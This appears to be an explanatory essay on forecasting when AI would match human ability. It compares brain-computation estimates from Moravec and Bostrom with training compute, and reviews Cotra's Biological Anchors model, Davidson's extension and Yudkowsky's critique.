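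The forecasters therefore did not neglect software. Bostrom and Kurzweil are better described as having mis-specified the problem. They treated hardware and software as separate requirements with separate timetables, and they expected progress in neuroscience to determine when the software would be ready. If they had been right, a delay in neuroscience would have delayed AI however fast computers became. Neuroscience did fall behind, but AI advanced anyway because researchers could train larger networks.

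Moravec said that software depends on hardware, and that part of his forecast has held up better than the rest. He didn't specify how much computing the search for the software would take. His brain estimate gave the speed needed to run a finished program, but he also used it to judge when researchers' computers would be good enough to create one.

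## Was operations per second the wrong thing to measure?

Operations per second was an incomplete measure, because producing an AI system today depends on training compute, the total number of operations used in training. Blue Gene/L was far from adequate by that measure in 2005, since it would have needed about twelve years to do as much computing as a brain does, by Moravec's estimate, in thirty years of life. This explains a good part of the delay but not all of it, because Blue Gene/L could have trained one of the most important neural networks of the following decade in a few hours.

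### The lifetime calculation

People take decades to learn what they know, and their brains work the whole time. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed the total is:

10^14 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 operations

Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second gives 10^24 operations over thirty years. Blue Gene/L ran at 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second when Bostrom wrote his 2005 postscript, so a year of nonstop running would have given 8 × 10^21. It could keep pace with a brain, but it was 12 to 120 times too slow to do thirty years of a brain's computing in one year.

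Training runs of that size came about fifteen years later. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations. *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (Bhatia, 2026) gives totals for several of OpenAI's other models. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

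| Brain estimate (ops) | Fastest supercomputer reached that speed | Operations in thirty years | A language model trained with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2005 | 10^23 | GPT-3, 2020 (3 × 10^23) |
| 10^15 | 2008 | 10^24 | GPT-3.5, 2022 (2.6 × 10^24) |
| 10^16 | 2011 | 10^25 | GPT-4, 2023 (2.1 × 10^25) |
| 10^17 | 2018 | 10^26 | Grok 4, 2025 (5 × 10^26) |

Moravec's figure gives a date of 2005 as a speed, but about 2020 if it is used to estimate the total computation in thirty years of learning. The later date fits the history of AI much better. By then GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each. But 2020 was still too early for human-level AI, which would have to do nearly all the intellectual work people can, and GPT-3 couldn't.

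One reason is that models learn less efficiently than people. Someone who takes in 30,000 words a day encounters about 330 million in thirty years, while GPT-3 learned from the equivalent of more than 200 billion. Training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, took nearly 10^27 operations by Bhatia's figures, or 1,000 to 10,000 human lifetimes' worth. Training compute also varies between developers. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic said its leading models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, and often considerably less. The lifetime total is therefore a rough guide to scale, and exceeding it doesn't guarantee anything.

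The gap between the two dates shrinks from fifteen years in the table's first row to seven in its last because AI developers enlarged their training runs faster than supercomputers improved. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the supercomputer record has taken nearly two years to double.

### What the forecasters knew about training

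Moravec had already separated training from use in 1998. One of his examples was Sphinx II, a speech recognition program that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, which learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Developers spent months or years training programs of this kind, but every customer's copy came already trained. Moravec expected robots to work the same way. Large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would process large sets of examples and condense the results into programs that the manufacturer could copy into every robot.

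Moravec didn't say how long such training would take, but we can calculate it from his numbers. If a robot's brain runs at 10^14 ops, the factory computer runs at 10^17 and does thirty years' worth of a brain's computing in 10^6 seconds, or 12 days. If the robot's brain costs $1,000, the factory computer costs $1 million at the same price per operation. Moravec's $1,000 threshold therefore happens to allow plenty of extra computing power for training, while a forecast based only on when the first supercomputer reaches 10^14 ops allows none.

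Bostrom also saw that only one AI needs to learn a skill. Once it becomes outstanding in some field, he wrote, later ones can load its connection strengths and skip the training. He treated this as a reason to expect fast progress after human-level AI, but didn't estimate what the first round of training would require.

Paul Christiano has argued that anyone who estimated the compute needed for training would have seen that an early date couldn't work. Training requires running a network a huge number of times, so a computer that can only just run the network can't train it in a reasonable time. He also doubted that people who expected AI to come from neural networks would have imagined one that filled a whole computing cluster, since networks were so much smaller then.

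### AlexNet and GPT-2 on Blue Gene/L

If training compute were the whole explanation, the important models of the 2010s should have been out of reach in 2005. AlexNet is a good test. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built this image recognition network in 2012, and its wide margin of victory in the ImageNet contest persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs, going through the whole set about 90 times. Learning from one photograph once takes about 4.3 billion operations:

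4.3 × 10^9 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 5 × 10^17 operations

Blue Gene/L could have done that many in about half an hour. Real training is slower, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that recent AI chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in the main stage of training. The table applies the same percentages to Blue Gene/L.

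| Model | Training compute | Time at full speed | Time at 15% to 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 32 minutes | 1.5 to 3.6 hours |
| GPT-1, 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 19 hours | 2 to 5 days |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 5 × 10^21 | 7 months | 1.7 to 4.1 years |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 37 years | 100 to 240 years |

These percentages may be too high for a 2005 machine. Blue Gene/L had about 131,000 processors by the end of that year, and AlexNet's training adjusted the network after every 128 photographs, so each processor would have had little work to do between adjustments. But even at 1% efficiency, training AlexNet would have taken a little over two days, while training GPT-2 would have taken about 60 years.

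Training compute therefore rules out GPT-3 in 2005 and makes GPT-2 very impractical, but it doesn't rule out AlexNet or GPT-1. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997, when Bostrom's forecast started, could have trained AlexNet in 11 to 26 days at the efficiencies in the table. Missing software is a good explanation for the absence of GPT-1, because the Transformer wasn't invented until 2017. It explains the absence of AlexNet less well, because researchers had been training networks of the same general type by backpropagation since 1989, although AlexNet added some useful improvements.

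### What AI researchers could afford

Few AI researchers had access to a machine like Blue Gene/L, which belonged to Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec said that most supercomputers were used to design weapons or break codes, and that even the national weather service had to use cheaper machines. The supercomputers that played chess were being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories. Moravec had run learning programs for weeks over the holidays on a few dozen ordinary workstations, but he couldn't do this routinely because their regular users complained that the machines were slow.

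According to Moravec, AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS for thirty years because researchers kept moving to cheaper machines. A computer of very roughly that speed cost as much as a supercomputer in the 1950s, a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 by the mid-1980s and $1,000 in 1990.

AlexNet fits this account well. Training it would take about 32 years at 500 MIPS, Moravec's figure for the computers running AI programs in 1998, if each instruction counts as one operation. It would take a year and a half at 10,000 MIPS, his figure for home computers in 2009. Krizhevsky trained it in five to six days on two gaming graphics cards that had sold for about $500 each. The computing power a graduate student could buy is a far better guide to when AlexNet appeared than the supercomputer record.

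The developers of large language models didn't wait for $1,000 hardware. David Villa, another commentator on Moravec's article, had asked in 1998 why nobody would spend $20 million on a computer for AI, if only to prove that human-level intelligence was possible. Moravec replied that it would take at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few people thought the investment would pay off. He compared AI to atomic physics before the Second World War, which had little support until governments saw the prospect of a bomb. Because computing power grew exponentially with time but only linearly with money, he was happy to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020", an offhand date earlier than any in his article.

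His guess about the cost was reasonable. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released. Bostrom had suggested a similar scale in his 2000 postscript, where he wrote that the relevant measure for dating superintelligence was the computing power that, say, $100 million could buy. That amount was a better threshold than $1,000 for producing a large language model, but neither writer could predict when anyone would spend it.

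### Experiments and training data

Developers also need compute for all the runs that come before the final one. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on research and development compute at three companies. The final runs accounted for 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Experiments tend to use hardware less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending.

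If the final run was between a tenth and a quarter of the work, developing GPT-2 on Blue Gene/L would have taken between 7 and 40 years. It is then much less plausible that anyone could have developed it in the 2000s, although a project in 2019 may have needed fewer experiments than the companies in the study did. AlexNet would still have taken less than two days in total.

Experiments also help researchers find better methods, as Shulman noted, so a shortage of compute can look like a shortage of ideas. AI companies now have far more room for trial and error than researchers had in 2005, when they couldn't have completed even one training run on the scale of GPT-4's. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 in a month.

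Moravec had anticipated some of this when he told Hanson that perfecting bigger AI systems would take "a lot more attention to detail, experimentation and data gathering" than researchers had managed so far. Before AlexNet, the main thing missing was probably data. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released in 2009. They had hired tens of thousands of people to label the pictures through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks that Amazon opened only in November 2005. A well-funded laboratory could have paid for the labels earlier, but few researchers then thought so many pictures would be worth the trouble.

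For language models, a lack of data is a weaker explanation. Although OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from web pages recommended by users of Reddit, a discussion site that opened in 2005, there was plenty of other text. In 2006 Google published statistics on word sequences from about a trillion words of public web pages, several times as much text as GPT-3 would learn from.

### Communication between processors

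Another possibility is that arithmetic is the wrong kind of work to count, because a large computer can spend more time moving data than calculating with it. The Graph500 benchmark measures how fast a computer moves data, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The computer builds a huge random network of points and links, then times how quickly it can follow every link, working outwards from a starting point.

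In May 2015, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* used this unit to compare computers with the brain. It argued that communication is likely to become a bottleneck as computers grow, since the number of connections they need rises faster than the number of processors. The brain also seems to invest heavily in communication, using at least 10% of its energy for it. And signals between neurons are easier to count than "operations", which nobody knows how to define for a brain. The calculation treats each signal crossing a synapse as one link followed:

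1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 signals per second = 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The best computer at the time reached 2.3 × 10^13, just above the bottom of the range. By this measure, supercomputers were only starting to match the brain nine years after passing Moravec's figure. They are still within the range. Japan's Fugaku led an earlier Graph500 list with 2.0 × 10^14, and in November 2025 NVIDIA announced a record of 4.1 × 10^14, using 8,192 of its H100 chips.

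AI Impacts put the cost of matching the brain at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Because prices were dropping about tenfold every four years, it also guessed that this cost would fall below $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years, or between 2022 and 2029. The decline looks much slower so far. Denain and Wu assume a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the H800, a close relative of the H100. At that price, NVIDIA's record system would cost $12,000 to $25,000 an hour, and matching the brain would cost between about $540 and $38,000. Smaller systems might be cheaper for the same work, but on these figures the early end of the forecast was wrong.

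Like the old brain figures, TEPS describes the speed needed to run something like a brain and leaves out the learning. It is also a poor match for how current AI works. A computer tracing links through a random network has to fetch data from unpredictable places, whereas language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which lets a chip reuse data it has already fetched. AI Impacts also pointed out differences between the benchmark and the brain. For example, each point in the benchmark's network has 32 links on average, while a neuron has thousands.

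Communication still matters, as Moravec found when delays ruined his attempts to run a robot program on thousands of small processors. Bostrom mentioned in 1998 that a shortage of connections between chips had been a bottleneck in building neural networks. A November 2026 index in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* compares AI hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s. But slow communication mainly lowers training efficiency, so the Blue Gene/L calculation already allows for it.

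### Would a better measure have helped at the time?

Interest in training compute predates large language models, but it may still look like a good measure only because we now know when those models arrived. Moravec drew the basic distinction in 1998. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, plotted the training compute of major AI systems since AlexNet and found it doubling every few months. Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, used a human lifetime as one of several comparisons. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, Vanessa Kosoy recalled that Cotra's lifetime figure was about ten times what the biggest models of the time used. But Cotra's model came out a few months after GPT-3, and neither Moravec nor Bostrom had used the idea to forecast a date.

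If Bostrom had used the lifetime total in 1997, his forecast would have moved later by only five to seven and a half years. To fit thirty years of a brain's computing into one year, a computer has to be about 32 times as fast as the brain, which takes five more doublings. For Moravec's estimate, the necessary speed is 3.2 × 10^15 operations per second, and supercomputers reached it by 2011. Switching from speed to total operations therefore accounts for about six of the fifteen years between Blue Gene/L and GPT-3. For the other nine, a fast enough computer existed, but AI researchers couldn't get it or didn't yet know what to do with it.

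The next table shows when someone using this measure would have expected training runs to reach 10^23 to 10^24 operations, depending on the year of the forecast. The dates are based on Bostrom's assumption that computing power doubles every 12 or 18 months.

| Starting point | Operations | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer of December 1997, running for a year | 5 × 10^19 | 2009 to 2012 | 2014 to 2019 |
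| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 2030 to 2033 | 2039 to 2044 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 5 × 10^21 | 2023 to 2026 | 2025 to 2030 |

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 crossed these levels in 2020 and 2022. The 1997 forecast is too early because it assumes AI researchers would have the world's fastest computer to themselves for a year. The other two are too late because they assume constant budgets, while developers were spending far more on each new model. A forecaster in 2012 would have been off by at least eight years, even with the right unit and target.

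The supercomputer record overstated the computing available to AI researchers in 2005, but a forecast that started from it today would understate what they have. LineShine, which leads the June 2026 list (TOP500, 2026), could do 10^23 operations in about 13 hours at its Linpack speed, but it would need 14 years to do the nearly 10^27 that went into GPT-6 Astra. AI companies have built data centres that are much faster than any listed supercomputer at the low-precision arithmetic their models use.

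## How did the 2020 Biological Anchors model change the method, and how has it fared?

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated when someone could afford to train a brain-like model, instead of when computers would run as fast as a brain. It predicted the size of the largest training runs of 2025 and 2026 fairly closely, but it assumed that algorithms would improve much more slowly than they have. Its median date for transformative AI, about 2052, now looks too late, though nobody can score it properly until such AI arrives.

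### What Cotra changed

Cotra wrote the report at the foundation that had published Carlsmith's study of the brain. She forecast transformative AI, which isn't quite the same as human-level AI. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the model defines transformative AI as a single trained model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were run. Cotra pictured world economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%.

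The model first estimates how many operations it would take to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms, and then when a developer could afford them. Like Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts, it accounts for hardware prices, but it also allows for developers spending more on each training run and for better algorithms reducing the compute they need.

Cotra also replaced the single threshold with six estimates of training compute based on biology. She gave each a range and a probability, then combined them. The table shows the median of each range.

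| Anchor | Basis | Median operations | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | the brain's speed | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | the brain's speed and the size of the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the brain's speed | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the brain's speed | 10^38 | 15% |
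| Evolution | all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | | more than evolution | 10% |

### How the anchors work

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They start from the computing a model does per subjective second, which is the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. For a model that reads text, a subjective second is the time it takes to read three or four words. Cotra took Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by ten, to 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, because she expected engineers' designs to be somewhat less efficient than evolution's.

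She then estimated how many parameters such a model would have. Networks typically do 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input, and she thought they would need to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second to keep pace with people. She settled on about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. The training compute is then:

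training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations per subjective second, and H is the horizon length, meaning how much experience the model needs to get one useful learning signal. K × P^α is the number of signals a model with P parameters needs, with α at about 0.8. A network that predicts the next word gets a signal almost at once, while someone learning to run a company may wait years. Short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, medium ones from there to about 12 days, and long ones up to 32 years. The median medium horizon is 8.8 hours, about a working day, so 3 × 10^34 operations would provide about 10^14 learning signals.

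Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and one of her sketches shows why. In it, a fixed fraction of the training goes to the shortest lessons, the same fraction of the remainder goes to lessons of the next length, and so on up to 32 years. The average lesson lasts 15 minutes if the fraction is 80%, but 4.4 years if it is 20%.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra took the 10^24 operations of a brain's first 32 years and multiplied them by a thousand, partly because models need far more data than people do and partly because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She then ruled out totals below 10^23, the amount DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft program AlphaStar, and gave less weight to totals up to 10^27. AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million to train, so she reasoned that some company would already have paid for a slightly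 larger run if that were enough to transform the economy. These adjustments brought the median to 10^28.

The evolution anchor treats natural selection as one enormous training run. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 operations

Under the genome anchor, a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but has to learn over horizons of one to 32 years. Evolution produced large brains by searching through compact genomes, and perhaps engineers could do the same. Cotra was sceptical because, by this reasoning, it would have cost about $2 million to train a model that could learn new games as well as a mouse-sized brain might, and nobody had produced one.

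### From training compute to a date

Epoch AI's summary lists the assumptions used to turn these totals into dates. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra set the halving time at two years and the limit at a thousandfold reduction. In her central case, the largest run of 2025 cost $1 billion, at 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar.

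The next table applies these assumptions to the median of the medium-horizon anchor, using a simplified version of the model in which the American economy grows 3% a year.

| Year | Cost of largest run | Operations per dollar | Operations affordable | Operations required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^32 |
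| 2045 | $440 billion | 10^20 | 4.5 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

The affordable amount of compute overtakes the required amount in about 2044. By then spending has reached its ceiling, and algorithms have been at their limit since 2040. The full model uses distributions instead of medians. In 2020 it estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

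### Growth rates, forecast and observed

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander asked in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* why a model with such good premises had produced a date that no longer seemed plausible. He relied on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, which compared growth rates in a successor to Cotra's model with data from Epoch AI. The table gives annual growth, and the forecasts are Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025.

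| | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4-fold | about 2.5-fold |
| Operations per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Physical compute | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.3- to 2.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Physical compute also depends on how long a training run lasts, which Cotra's model did not include.

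The table makes her spending forecast look worse than it was, because she expected a surge until 2025 and slower growth afterwards. Her assumptions imply a largest training run of 4 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and 7.5 × 10^26 in 2026. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 in 2026. Her forecast was close for both years, even though the largest runs were around 10^23 operations when she made it.

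Alexander's review puts the forecasters' expected total growth at 3.6-fold a year. This may be a slip, since the review gives the same figure for the observed growth of physical compute alone, and Crox put the original growth rate in the successor model at about 2.5-fold.

The difference in growth rates can shift the forecast by decades. Suppose, for example, that effective compute has to grow a trillionfold from its 2020 level. At 10.7-fold a year, that takes about 12 years, until 2032. At 3.6-fold, it takes about 22 years, until 2042. At 2.5-fold, it takes 30 years, until 2050, which is close to Cotra's median.

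### Where the algorithmic error came from

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it was as accurate as AlexNet, and recorded the compute this took. The 2019 network, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement a year.

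She had a little other evidence. Software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved its running time on the same hardware every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Paul Christiano, who knew Katja Grace's 2013 study of six other fields, thought its findings were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then chose a slower rate of progress than Hernandez and Brown had found. Researchers could measure their progress on image recognition directly, but not on a transformative model, because nobody had trained one. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said that many readers would want to change this adjustment, and that some might prefer a faster rate than Hernandez and Brown's.

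Most of the error came from Hernandez and Brown's estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between their 1.7-fold and the later estimate of 3.0-fold accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the gap for most of the anchors, and Cotra's adjustment accounts for the rest. Alexander attributes the low figure to the choice of task, because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target for which researchers had already found the simplest improvements, and measured progress can be ten times faster on a hard task than on an easy one. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this explanation. They found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, and a test fixed at the 2012 level would miss much of such a gain.

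The limits on algorithmic progress mattered as much as the rate. Cotra capped improvement for the short-horizon anchor at a hundredfold. The next table repeats the simplified calculation with different assumptions and shows when the median requirement becomes affordable.

| Assumptions | Short horizon | Medium horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's own | 2035 | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, up to her limits | 2034 | 2044 |
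| Threefold a year, with no limit | 2028 | 2032 |
| The same, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year after 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |

If efficiency triples every year, it reaches the limit of a thousandfold improvement in a little over six years. After that, the faster rate makes no difference. Alexander wrote that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones, but in this calculation that is true only if one also removes the limit.

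The rows without limits are also too simple, because they assume constant growth. In the last row, a developer spends about $200 billion on a single training run in 2030. Spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long after that, and the price of computing may fall more slowly than it used to. But AI could speed up the research that improves algorithms and chips, pushing growth above the recent trend.

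Even the observed rate of algorithmic progress is an estimate. The standard threefold figure uses data up to 2023 and covers only the initial stage of training, while MIRI's much higher figure covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages.

### What critics saw at the time

Alexander credits two critics with finding the model's weak point, its forecast of algorithmic progress. One of them, the blogger Nostalgebraist, mainly argued that the whole model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. Nostalgebraist added in passing that Cotra had based that forecast on one paper about image classifiers, and had spent her time on the wrong things. The passing criticism turned out to be more important than the main one, which has not mattered much so far because hardware prices fell roughly as Cotra expected.

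Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he was writing two years later and had more data. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used wide ranges for the compute required but single values for the price of computing and the rate of algorithmic progress. In the table above, changing only the assumptions about algorithms moves the medium-horizon date by twelve years. If Cotra had treated those assumptions as uncertain, the model would have given early dates more probability. Instead, it gave less than 10% to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

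Using other forecasters' inputs would have made the model's error worse. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports the results of running the model with figures from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, in a 2022 forecasting tournament. With those figures, the model gave a probability of about 35% for transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters' own median was 3.75%. So it wasn't obvious at the time that a careful reader should move Cotra's date earlier.

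In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra moved her median forecast earlier, to 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversations, and less to events in the world. In 2026, Alexander supposed that her timelines had shortened further, but he gave no date for them.

### Davidson's extension

Biological Anchors assumes AI has no effect on the economy or on research until the transformative model arrives. In 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a successor that removed this assumption. It starts with AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and estimates how much longer it takes to reach 100%. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to 100% requires 10,000 times as much effective compute.

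At 2.5-fold growth a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes ten years. In Davidson's model it takes about three and a half, because growth speeds up along the way. Investors put in more as AI becomes useful, and AI that can do part of the research helps improve both algorithms and chips. Counting the work of these earlier systems brings the date forward, as he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Alexander gives the resulting median as 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's.

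Crox's recalculation of this model moves full automation from 2040 to about 2030. Epoch AI's growth rates, which Alexander credits for the change, account for only about half of it. By themselves they moved the date to late 2034. Crox also cut the effective compute needed for full automation 5,000-fold, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32. He based the lower figure on a guess that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and admitted the guess was hard to ground in evidence. His scenarios put full automation between 2026 and 2035. The earliest, with full automation by the end of 2026, has all but failed.

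### What a corrected date can show

The data on compute test the model's inputs, but not its claim about how much compute is enough. That claim can't be tested yet because there is no agreement that human-level or transformative AI has arrived. A recalculated date of 2030 matches many current forecasts, but those forecasts could be wrong too. Daniel Kokotajlo later recalled that he put his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet when it was new and got a median of about 2030. Since the model can give different dates depending on the values entered, a match with current forecasts is only weak evidence that its structure is right.

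Which anchors AI has already passed depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given result has halved every two years, GPT-6 Astra's training is equivalent to about 8 × 10^27 operations with 2020 algorithms, just short of the lifetime anchor. If algorithmic efficiency has instead grown threefold a year, the total is 7 × 10^29, and the next anchor above it is the short-horizon one. At tenfold a year, which was Ho's best guess, the total is 10^33, well past the short-horizon anchor and within a factor of three of the genome anchor.

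Some evidence suggests that the requirements were too high. A model with 10^11 to 10^12 active parameters does about 10^12 to 10^13 operations per subjective second, at least a thousand times fewer than Cotra's 10^16. She thought the lifetime anchor was most likely to be right if 10^11 or 10^12 operations per subjective second were enough, which she considered quite unlikely. Today's models are close to that range, but they may fall short of what she meant by transformative.

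Alexander draws the opposite lesson about horizon length. He argues that a horizon of seconds must be too short, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is moving through tasks that take hours. But he bases this on METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task would take a person, while Cotra's horizon concerns how often a model gets feedback in training. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token, with feedback after each one, now complete tasks that take people hours. This supports an idea Cotra considered plausible, that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer ones. It doesn't show that short horizons are enough, because developers also train models on longer tasks.

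Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended a more modest use of the model. If it only sets rough limits on when AI is likely to arrive, an arrival in the 2030s would not refute it, since the method it assumes, training one huge model with slowly improving algorithms, may not be the fastest way to reach transformative AI. Such an arrival would still count against the model's probabilities, which put the chance of arrival before 2030 at only about 8%.

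## Can a comparison with the brain date AI at all?

A comparison with the brain can't date AI by itself. The date depends on how much computing the eventual method needs, and the brain is only loose evidence about that. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in 2021 against brain-based forecasts from Moravec's to Cotra's. The record since 2005 supports his argument against the old hardware thresholds. It gives less support to his view that forecasters should have thrown out Cotra's model, because the growth of compute has been a useful guide to progress in AI.

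### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky starts from three quantities that together determine when AI arrives: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but nobody has a good way to measure the second, and the third is almost completely unknown. AI arrives when the rising amount of available computing power meets the falling amount required, so forecasters can't date it from the hardware trend alone.

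He illustrates this with a joke law that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could date the disaster without knowing the IQ needed today.

Forecasters used the brain to estimate how much computing power AI would need. Yudkowsky objected that brains and computers use computation very differently. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can take only about 100 sequential steps to recognise a face, and it compensates by doing an enormous number of things in parallel. A chip does billions of steps one after another. Since a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but often not the reverse, he was confident that a machine could in principle match a person using fewer operations per second than a brain. He also argued that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than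 the thermodynamic minimum for its computation. One commenter, jacob_cannell, disagreed that the brain is wasteful, arguing that its efficiency is roughly at the physical limits for practical computers.

If brains and computers use a resource very differently, matching the brain's supply of it is weak evidence of when computers will match its abilities. Yudkowsky uses energy as an example. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so the same reasoning implies that AI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, and they could generate that much power before computers existed. People see that this is absurd because they know how differently bodies and chips use energy. He thinks comparing computing operations seems more sensible only because people know so little about how brains or future AIs use them.

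A forecaster therefore has to estimate the compute required by a method that may not have been invented yet. In 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, combined 107 models. Researchers then had no standard way to improve a single model by using much more compute. Yudkowsky argues that Moravec could not have known in 1988 that AI would come to depend on enormous training runs. Yudkowsky also expected Cotra's calculation, with its 10^13 rounds of training on a model of 3 × 10^14 parameters, to be just as inapplicable to whatever method came first.

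### Uninformative, or too late?

Yudkowsky claims that the biological estimates in Cotra's model carry almost no information about when AI will arrive, and also that her median of about 2050 was too late. These claims fit together awkwardly, since it's hard to say in which direction a meaningless number is wrong. A character representing Open Philanthropy raises this objection in the essay, and Yudkowsky grants that it is partly fair. He replies that he judges the dates too late based on his own, quite different view of AI, rather than on the biological estimates.

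He expected earlier dates because, as knowledge accumulates, the most efficient known way of building AI needs less compute. He described a range of compute requirements, from running a single brain up to rerunning evolution, which would take about 10^43 operations. In 1960, researchers given an unlimited computer might have had to simulate evolution. By 2020 they knew about gradient descent, which trains a neural network by many small corrections, and this had lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude. He expected more such reductions. Researchers also look for shortcuts, so if the known route led to AI only in 2050, somebody would probably find a faster one first.

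This argument suggests that AI will arrive earlier than the brain comparison implies, but not how much earlier. It would have been misleading in 1988, when the compute requirement was also going to fall, because it would have suggested that AI would arrive before Moravec's computers did. Yudkowsky raises this problem himself. He answers that Moravec's figure was probably more computing than a machine needs in principle, but was useless for timing because nobody knew how quickly researchers would learn to use that much computing. He also acknowledges his own bad forecast from 1999, when he was a teenager and gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that would far surpass people.

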